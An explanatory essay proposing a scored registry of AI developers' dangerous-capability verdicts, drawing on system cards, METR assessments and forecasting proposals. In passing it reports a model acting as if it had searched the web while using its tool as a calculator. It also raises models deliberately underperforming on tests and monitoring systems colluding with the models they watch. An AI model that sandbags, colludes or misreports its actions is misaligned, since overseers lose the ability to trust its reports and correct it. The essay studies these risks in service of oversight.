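# Designing a scored track record of AI dangerous-capability determinations

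## What is a dangerous-capability determination, and why keep score of them?

A dangerous-capability determination is a dated verdict, from an AI developer or an outside evaluator, on whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm. The usual worries are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or carry out AI research with little human help. Developers reach these verdicts before they release a model and publish them in a system card, a document that describes how the company tested the model and what it found. The safeguards the company has to put in place depend on the verdict. Developers seldom say how likely they think a verdict is to be wrong, and they seldom check it later. A scored track record would change that. It would be a public list of verdicts, each with a date and a probability, which someone later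 marks right or wrong, much as meteorologists grade their rain forecasts.

### Thresholds and what crossing one sets off

Each verdict refers to a safety framework, a company's published policy for handling severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards.

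OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including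 at least one that the model has not reached.

A below-threshold call is a determination that a model has not reached the threshold, which lets the company release it without the extra protections. If the call is wrong, a model that needed those protections lacks them. Wrongly deciding that a model has reached the threshold costs money and frustrates legitimate users, but companies can undo that mistake. Keeping score is mostly useful for tracking wrong below-threshold calls.

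### How developers word a verdict

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, is a typical case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives the verdict on AI self-improvement in one sentence: "It does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement." OpenAI based this verdict on five tests, which covered freelance software work, the replication of research papers, machine-learning competitions, code changes by OpenAI's own staff, and the diagnosis of research problems that had each taken up more than a day of an OpenAI team's time. The model scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on four of the tests and made what OpenAI called meaningful gains on the last. OpenAI described the overall result as a modest improvement that fell short of the threshold. It did not give a probability that the verdict was correct or a date by which the verdict should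 be checked.

The same model was also below High on cybersecurity. OpenAI forecast that its models would cross that threshold "in the near future", again without giving a date.

The second kind of verdict is that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, put Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI had given the third kind of verdict four weeks earlier, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still unreleased. That was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI tightened protection of the model's weights, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

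Developers often give the third verdict by saying how they are treating a model. OpenAI is "treating" Astra as High in biology, as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, uses similar wording for CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known weapons). Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so.

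Some of these wordings are more useful for scoring than others. "Below" and "reached" are claims about the model that can turn out to be false. "We cannot rule it out" is a claim about the evaluator's evidence, so almost nothing learned later could contradict it. An evaluator who gave that verdict every time would have no errors on record but would have told the public very little.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

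Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts or more computing. It matters because a model that fails to build a working exploit may lack the ability, or may have had too little time or the wrong tools, while a model that succeeds clearly has the ability. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound and says that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, and different scaffolding (the software around a model that supplies tools and memory) might bring out more.

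One of the Astra tests shows that a result can depend on when the tester stops. OpenAI's security staff asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and gave it no hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. The build it attacked turned out to lack some of the production defenses, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

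The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tests are messier and perhaps more typical. The model's main novelty was compaction, which lets it continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows and found it clearly better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. It passed four simulated network operations that GPT-5 had failed. Irregular, an outside security lab, did not have time to make full use of compaction and found the model about equal to GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium and 1 hard. The two sets of tests differed, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. METR also tried compaction and saw no significant gain over its usual setup. An evaluator can't know in advance whether better elicitation will reveal more capability.

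Refusals cause a related problem. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI recorded 63% for Astra when it counted refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes. OpenAI's marker was an expert baseline of 80%, so whether the model exceeded it depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI chose the cautious count.

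The lower-bound argument covers only the ability to do the tested task, whereas thresholds are about harm in the world. A model can also do better on a test than it would in practice. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because in one case the model failed with the flaw it had been given and then succeeded by recalling a different published one. METR told OpenAI that benchmarks tend to overestimate what systems can do in the areas METR cares about. A track record would have to allow for tests that overstate capability as well as tests that understate it.

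### Where judgment comes in

A determination requires judgment because most thresholds describe what someone could do with a model, and people have to decide whether the test scores show that. OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three of its cyber tests was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighed "the totality of the evidence" and recommended against the rating. The cut-offs on individual tests are often matters of opinion too. For three new biology tests in the Astra card, OpenAI set the cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said each time that setting one was difficult.

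The evidence can also be mixed. A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it can functionally replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. The model did very well on the automated tests, beating the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at designing RNA sequences and improving on every measure when given more time and graded reports of earlier attempts. In a planning exercise, graders could not reliably tell specialist teams' work from generalists' when both had the model's help. However, expert testers found that it rarely produced new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, but a third gave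 it zero out of four.

Anthropic based its determination on the weaknesses. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it is a judgment that depends on a small number of people. Most of the expert testing also used an earlier version of the model that lacked its trained refusals. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, and said this modestly reduced its confidence.

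Once a test is saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for it to distinguish between them, a determination rests almost entirely on judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating progress. Recent models have passed the best human scores on many of the older task-based tests, so Anthropic did not run those on Mythos 5.1. The largest factor in its decision that the model was below the threshold was the experience of its own staff, who had used the model daily and did not find it close to replacing them. The other factor was that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of research attributable to AI. Anthropic has redacted many of those measures from its public risk report. METR's outside testing was consistent with the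 conclusion, but readers have little to check it against. When the next version came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed the discussion of this threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here", and there is no agreed way to find out whether that accusation is unfair.

### What a score would add

Evaluators express doubt in words, which don't show how much their confidence has changed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, held that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold, "with less confidence than for any prior model". By August the company was again reporting lower confidence than in its earlier risk reports. This wording could describe a fall from 99% to 95%, which would be unremarkable, or one from 80% to 60%, which would mean that the company had released a model with a 40% chance of having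 crossed the threshold.

The basic reason to keep score is to let readers use past system cards to judge how far to trust the next one. That requires each determination to have a probability, which can be compared with how often such determinations prove true, and a date by which to check it. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came closer to this than most. METR judged that, absent a significant break in the trend, further development in the next six months was unlikely to enable the dangers it was looking for. It tied this judgment to a projection that models would not, in that time, reliably reach a 20-hour "time horizon" (the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds half the time). The assessment therefore has a date and something to measure, and lacks only a numerical probability in place of "unlikely".

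If an evaluator makes twenty determinations that a model is below a danger threshold, each with 95% confidence, on average one should prove wrong. If the confidence is accurate and the determinations are independent, four or more would prove wrong less than 2% of the time. If four do, readers should treat the evaluator's next "95%" as something closer to 80%. Evaluators or readers could use past errors to widen the error bars on later determinations, and a bad enough record could trigger an independent review before the next release. Several people have proposed parts of such a scheme, and there are already cases in which evaluators underestimated a model.

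Precaution at one threshold doesn't remove the need for an accurate determination at the next. If a company applies the safeguards whenever it is unsure, it hardly matters whether the model was really over that threshold, and Anthropic says that it may spend less time on the question once the safeguards are in place. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview card, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 also puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. But Anthropic still treats its models as past CB-1 and judges them to be below CB-2, and the CB-2 judgment now needs to be right.

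The more serious doubt is that there may never be enough cases to score. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Astra cards each contain about two explicit below-threshold calls. An evaluator who is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of getting five calls in a row right, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance, so a clean run of five does little to tell them apart. The calls also aren't independent. Successive models come from the same company, and largely the same people judge them with overlapping tests, so one mistake is likely to repeat.

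Many determinations are also hard to check. No one will have a team build a novel weapon to find out whether Mythos 5.1 could have stood in for its missing specialist. The tests change too. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of the three cyber tests behind its verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had also dropped the research-diagnosis test from its self-improvement suite after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions, which would lower any model's score. These changes don't make the November 2025 verdict wrong, but anyone grading it now would first have to decide what to measure.

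## What has been proposed so far?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to run a public registry of dangerous-capability determinations. Several people have proposed parts of one, and two groups have recorded forecasts about AI models and later checked them. These efforts differ mainly in what the forecast is about, which can be a test result, a model's behavior in ordinary use, the ability a model might show after more elicitation, or a disaster. Forecasts of test results can be checked quickly but are only loosely related to danger, while forecasts of disasters are directly about danger but may never have an outcome to be checked against.

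### Predicting tests before running them

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposed "prediction evaluations", which check whether developers can predict the results of tests they have not yet run. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, published the piece on April 9, 2024. Chan argues that evaluators can try only a small share of the conditions a model will meet after release. For example, people discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, only after GPT-3 was released, and it unexpectedly improved performance on many tasks. A developer who understands how test results carry over to new conditions should be able to predict some of the new results.

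The main example is a licensing regime, in which a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a high-risk model. The developer submits the model along with its own test results. The regulator then builds a second set of tests, of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. If the first set covered certain chemical weapons, the second might cover others. The developer's staff work in a monitored setting where they can't run the new tests. They read a detailed description of the tests and predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one. Finally, someone runs the tests and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

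Chan would take accuracy close to 50% as evidence that the developer understands its model poorly. The regulator could then ask for more extensive testing, attach conditions such as closer monitoring, or block deployment or further training until the developer predicts better. The choice would depend on how much harm the model could cause.

This partly solves the shortage of cases. A system card with two below-threshold calls adds two items to a track record, whereas a single prediction evaluation could add a hundred. Someone guessing at random would get at least 60% right about a quarter of the time on 20 evenly balanced questions, but less than 3% of the time on 100.

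The 50% mark is a poor standard, though, unless the model passes about half of the tests. If the model fails nine in ten tests, a developer who answers "no" every time scores 90% without understanding the model. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. This is a better standard because the control group can also answer "no" every time, and the developer would have to beat its score.

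Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead. If the new results also suggest that the model is safe, the developer may be justified in thinking so, even if some individual results were surprising. This objection is reasonable, but the direction of the surprises matters. A model that repeatedly exceeds its developer's predictions may have capabilities that the tests haven't yet revealed, and the developer would not notice the pattern without writing the predictions down.

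Chan also questions whether predictors differ enough in accuracy. If everyone is about equally bad at predicting, one experiment would show this, and repeating it for each new model would add little. Chan leaves open who should administer the checks and how much the developer may know about the tests. He suggests that developers begin with low-stakes trials of their own.

### A developer that checked its own forecasts

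OpenAI has since run a trial of a similar kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with what happened. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off just before an answer.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
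3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations.

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers updated their method after GPT-5.4 was released, so the final forecasts did not strictly precede the release. The test was still blind, because they froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

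The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation's forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. They did beat forecasts derived from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, but that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and covered only nine categories.

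The simulation was more useful when behavior changed a lot. Across several GPT-5-series releases, most of them analyzed in retrospect, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the difficult prompts also gave a prediction. The prompts were right in 7 of those 13 cases. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the simulation's median error as a factor of 1.5.

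The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers could investigate the error because they had a numerical forecast to compare with the outcome. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations, and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Changes in what users were asking mattered less. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch in how they generated responses, which they have since fixed.

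The trial shows that a developer can make numerical forecasts about its own model and publish the misses. But it measured how often a model misbehaves in everyday use, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a determined person could get the model to do. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a serious attempt to build a weapon would be much rarer. OpenAI also made and graded the forecasts itself, with no set consequence for a bad score.

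Outsiders could do a less accurate version. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with OpenAI's private data.

### Acting on the top of a predicted range

Forecasters could also predict how capable a model would prove to be if someone tried harder to draw out its abilities. Apollo Research (2024), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, wrote in "The Evals Gap" that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, and cannot put an upper bound on what a model can do. Critics in the discussion that followed doubted that tests could ever show that a model lacks an ability. One respondent conceded that strict guarantees are unattainable and suggested probabilistic predictions instead.

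Under this suggestion, an evaluator would record the money, staff time and computing used for elicitation, then predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much would achieve. The prediction would be a range of possible capability that allows for better methods in the future and for how wrong the evaluator's past predictions had been. If the 95% upper bound crossed the threshold, the developer would apply extra safeguards, even if the best estimate was below it. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a set of tests. A model that scores 30% today would need the safeguards if the upper bound on its score, after a determined elicitation effort, was 55%.

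This rule is attractive because it puts developers at a disadvantage when testing is weak. An evaluator who has barely tried to elicit a model's abilities should have a wide range, which is more likely to cross the threshold. However, the suggestion is only a sketch and doesn't specify who would judge the ranges or what would happen to an evaluator whose ranges were too narrow.

The ranges are easy to score in principle. If "95% upper bound" means that the evaluator sees a 5% chance of the model exceeding it, about one model in twenty should do so. If it means the top of an interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end, about one in forty should, so the evaluator would have to specify which meaning applies. Getting an outcome to score against is harder. The reply gave the example of an actor willing to spend $1 million on improving a model in four years' time, and it is difficult to see who would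 pay for that experiment on a model that was by then obsolete. Earlier dates and smaller budgets would make the predictions less ambitious but much easier to check.

The critics' underlying concern was that evaluators would end up presenting an expert guess as a statistical estimate. Another participant answered that nobody yet knows whether capability follows reliable trends as elicitation improves, and that finding out would take more data. If capability doesn't follow such trends, that would itself be a reason to develop AI more cautiously.

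### Forecasts as a tripwire

The economist Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that regulators act on forecasts of the disasters themselves, because tests may miss the capability that matters or detect it too late.

Under Abaluck's proposal, a government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. The systems would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI developer. Each would separately estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer went ahead with its plans. To protect trade secrets, the systems would run in secure environments and output only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Because the systems might collude with the models they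 are watching, Abaluck would use models from different sources and not tell developers which ones.

The probabilities would go onto a dashboard. A rule fixed in advance would combine them into one headline number, for instance by taking the highest. If that number crossed a threshold, the regulator would pause further development and people would carry out an extensive audit. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck doesn't specify the threshold, but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

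Each forecast has to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Abaluck lists five components that it must fix, with an example about a future OpenAI model:

1. **Condition:** OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use by software developers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.
2. **Outcome and severity:** an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people.
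3. **Horizon**, the date by which the forecast comes true or fails: June 1, 2029.
4. **Scope:** human deaths anywhere in the world.
5. **Causal role of the model:** access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial contributing factor.

Few determinations are anywhere near this specific. For example, OpenAI's determination about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's self-improvement capability specifies neither the period it covers nor what finding would prove it wrong.

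If OpenAI adds the safeguards or a regulator stops the release, the condition is never met and the forecast can't be scored. The more alarming a forecast is, the more likely it is to lead to a pause and go unchecked. Below-threshold calls are easier to score because the company usually goes on to release the model, and other people can then keep testing it.

A bad score matters less in Abaluck's proposal than in Chan's, because high forecast risk triggers the pause whatever the forecaster's record. The record matters earlier, since Abaluck would require the forecasting systems to perform well against human forecasters before a regulator relies on them. Until the systems match superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting), the regulator would also use superforecasters' predictions.

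Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, suggests that by mid-2026 the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. The comparison is indirect because the human forecasts all date from July 2024. It also doesn't test the main advantage Abaluck expects the systems to have, inside information.

### Fast questions in place of slow ones

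A disaster that kills a million people will hopefully never happen, so it can't be used to score forecasts. Abaluck proposes having the same systems also forecast things that happen more often, such as model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, signs that models can replicate themselves, and results on tests of persuasion. These questions resolve often enough to show whether inside information helps and to check the forecasters' calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities match how often things happen.

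Some of these fast questions are closely related to the slow ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network by a factor of about 52, while a skilled human achieved a factor of about 4. Abaluck suggests repeating the exercise with larger models and testing whether forecasters can predict the speedup. This would be a step toward judging forecasts about AI that improves itself.

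The same approach would suit determinations that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model could replace a missing specialist on a weapons team. An evaluator who says it couldn't might also predict how the model will score when an outside laboratory retests it in six months. If several such predictions turn out too low, readers have reason to doubt the main verdict.

The weakness is that someone may be good at the fast questions and bad at the slow ones. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) offers a little evidence on this. The survey collected predictions from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Some questions were about benchmark scores. Others asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models, under the version of its safety framework then in force, by the end of 2025.

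Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

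Forecasters did less well on OpenAI's risk levels:

| Would OpenAI report a higher risk level? | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

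One way to grade these is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (lower is better). The score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the pattern is what a skeptic about fast questions would expect. People who could predict test scores underestimated how much models would help novices with biological weapons, which is Epoch AI's main explanation for the miss.

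The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Forecasters had to predict what OpenAI would report, which meant guessing both how capable its models would become and how willing the company would be to report high risk. Epoch AI thinks some of them overestimated OpenAI's reluctance.

The survey also ran into trouble when OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, after the cybersecurity and autonomy questions had resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the weapons question would resolve as "ambiguous" because the new framework tracked those risks differently, but the final write-up counted it as a yes. Either ruling is defensible, but the forecasters' worst miss on risk levels counts only if the answer is yes. A registry would need to set a rule in advance for handling changes to a company's thresholds. The exercise continues with AI Futures Project's *Forecast how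 AI will progress in 2026*, which again asks about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and also about uplift, the extra help that people get from AI.

### What a registry of determinations would add

None of these efforts scores whether the determinations were correct. For example, none would record an error if OpenAI was wrong to place GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. Chan would score predictions of test results, and Abaluck would score forecasts of events. The survey came closest, but it scored outsiders on predicting what OpenAI would announce, so a forecaster could get a perfect score even if every announcement was mistaken.

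A registry would record that verdict when OpenAI published it, along with a probability and a date for checking it, and someone would later rule on whether it was right. Companies already publish these verdicts, so the registry would not need a licensing regime or access to a developer's code. It could start with old system cards. Most of the verdicts in them lack probabilities, so scoring them would show how often evaluators had been wrong but not whether they had been overconfident.

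A registry would also attach consequences to the evaluator's record. Under Abaluck's plan, a reassuring forecast does not set off the tripwire, even if the forecaster has often been too reassuring in the past. With a registry, several wrong "below threshold" verdicts could prompt an independent review even if the latest verdict was also "below threshold". Chan's proposal does count poor predictions against a developer, but it is designed for approving one model at a time and has no running public record for comparing companies.

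The other proposals would still be useful. A registry with only a few verdicts a year would take a long time to show which evaluators are good, so it would also need questions that resolve quickly. Chan's unseen tests are a good source of these. Abaluck's five components could be a first template for an entry, with the horizon and the outcome the most important.

There is no accepted method for the ruling itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists as open questions how to validate risk models and who should build and validate them. The European Union, in its code of practice, asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for modeling risk, but the researchers found no consensus on what those are. A registry would therefore have no standard test of whether a determination was right, so each entry would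 need criteria, set in advance, for what later evidence would count against it.

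## What would an entry have to say?

A stranger should be able to judge an entry a year later without asking the evaluator what it meant. It therefore needs ten fields: the exact model version, the capability and threat, the wording of the threshold, the elicitation method, the assumptions, a probability, a time horizon, resolution criteria, a signature, and a dated log of revisions. Developers already publish several of these in system cards.

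### Fixing the claim

Product names don't identify a model precisely enough. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If an entry named only "Claude 5.2", someone could retest Fable and mistake its refusals for a lack of ability.

Snapshots, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, cause a similar problem. METR (2026) tested a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If later training makes a model more capable, a sound verdict on an early snapshot can look like a mistake about the finished model. A developer could avoid this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

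The entry also has to name the capability and the threat, because a test may cover one and not the other. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that a version of the model without trained refusals scored within the range for its Tier 2 threshold on harmful manipulation. But the test used simulated people and appeared to be saturated, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. An entry that read "manipulation: below threshold" would not make clear whether the evaluator meant simulated people or real ones.

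An entry on AI research would have to say whether it concerns a model or the company that uses it, because the two are easy to confuse. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model, since the answers could differ. METR added that it was not checking compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a registry could not record its answers as findings about compliance.

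An entry should quote the threshold in full and give the policy's version number. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy set the AI research threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic acknowledges on its policy page that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and says it clarified the definition in version 3.1. If a shortage of computing power limits research, researchers could become twice as productive without AI capabilities improving twice as fast. An entry that cited only "the AI research threshold" could then be right on one reading and wrong on the other.

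### What the evaluator tried and what they assumed

The elicitation field covers the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and any fine-tuning. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) listed ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, a few named tasks, scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview. If a later tester gets much more out of the same model, they can use these details to work out whether METR missed something or just put in less effort. If an entry omits them, critics can attribute any later success to the evaluator's error, and the evaluator can attribute it to the later tester's extra effort.

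The evaluator should also specify how much elicitation the claim covers. For example, someone can test the claim that "the model cannot do this with up to $100,000 of computing." That spending limit should be higher than what the evaluator spent, since otherwise the entry only describes the evaluator's own test.

Sometimes the tests contribute little to the verdict. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. It could not find one and said it would need more hard tasks. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Anyone scoring the verdict later would need to know that it relied on the trend having held.

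Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want developers to list such assumptions openly. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they name three that evaluators make about any existing model:

1. They have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task.
3. They have elicited the model's full ability.

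Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse, because they can match the knowledge of likely attackers and get better access to the model than attackers would. They see no clear way to do so when the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might find routes to harm that no human would think of, or deliberately underperform on tests. They propose that outside experts review the justifications and that regulators halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

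A registry could adopt the list without the halt. If a determination proves wrong, the list would help show whether the evaluator overlooked a threat, chose a poor test or elicited too little of the model's capability. It would also show which other open entries share the failed assumption, so their evaluators could revise them.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what a list of assumptions might have exposed. The company argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, and it cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one and that the survey provided little evidence about risk in any case. It also objected that the argument did not consider that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If Anthropic had listed "only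 full automation is dangerous" as an assumption, readers could have challenged it immediately. METR still agreed with the conclusion because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it.

### Why "unlikely" cannot be scored

Suppose an evaluator describes twenty models as "unlikely" to have reached a threshold, and three of them turn out to have reached it. If "unlikely" meant a 15% chance, the evaluator's confidence matched the results exactly. If it meant 2%, three or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time (assuming the cases are independent), so the evaluator was almost certainly overconfident. Because "unlikely" could mean either, the evaluator can choose the more flattering meaning after seeing the results.

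"Cannot rule out" is even less useful, since it fits any probability above zero. Comparisons don't help much either. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic called its verdict that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A registry could assign each phrase a probability range, for example 10–30% for "unlikely". This might be the only option for old system cards, but evaluators could fairly object that they never meant those numbers. Using ranges would also give the same score to an evaluator who meant 10% and one who meant 30%.

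Readers also can't always tell from words how close a decision was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing a probability that the speedup exceeded 2, say 30%, would have conveyed that doubt without disclosing the confidential data behind it.

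The best objection to numbers is that evaluators may have no good way to produce them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to do so for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Their example was an argument that a model lacks the ability to make cyberattacks significantly more dangerous. They took a fragment with seven components and combined the confidence in each component in two ways:

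- **Product:** multiply the seven probabilities.
- **Sum of doubts:** add up the seven chances of being wrong and subtract the total from 100%.

Whether an evaluator multiplies the confidence in each component or subtracts the summed doubts from 100%, 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. If the evaluator is 95% sure of each, the first method gives 70% for the whole and the second gives 65%. The researchers doubted that anyone could reach 99.3% on components that involve uncertain future events, and they expected a full safety case to be harder still. The result depends on their assumptions that the components were independent and that all seven had to hold. Several separate arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence.

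Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence in this way, because looking for each source of doubt improves the safety case even when the final number is rough. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as the experts in a variation on the Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. A registry could record such an estimate next to the evaluator's own, though readers could compare their accuracy only after entries had resolved.

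Their number is the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. A registry needs the probability that the claim is true, since that is what later evidence bears on. The two can differ. In its review of the February risk report, METR found the argument inadequate but the conclusion correct.

The two numbers still constrain each other. If seven assumptions together guarantee a claim, the claim is at least as probable as all seven holding at once. An evaluator who is 95% sure of the claim but only 70% sure that all the assumptions hold must have some other reason for confidence, and the entry should include it.

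Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer can gain confidence by weakening the claim. For example, "no more than a 1% chance of damage above $10 billion" is easier to defend than "no cyber risk". A registry should therefore fix the claim before developers assign it a probability.

### Dates and criteria

Besides the horizon, an entry needs the date on which the evaluator formed the judgment. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, 2026, but appeared on November 9. By then METR had completed a larger assessment with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view. If a registry recorded only the publication date, scorers would judge METR's September verdict as if METR had already known what it learned in October.

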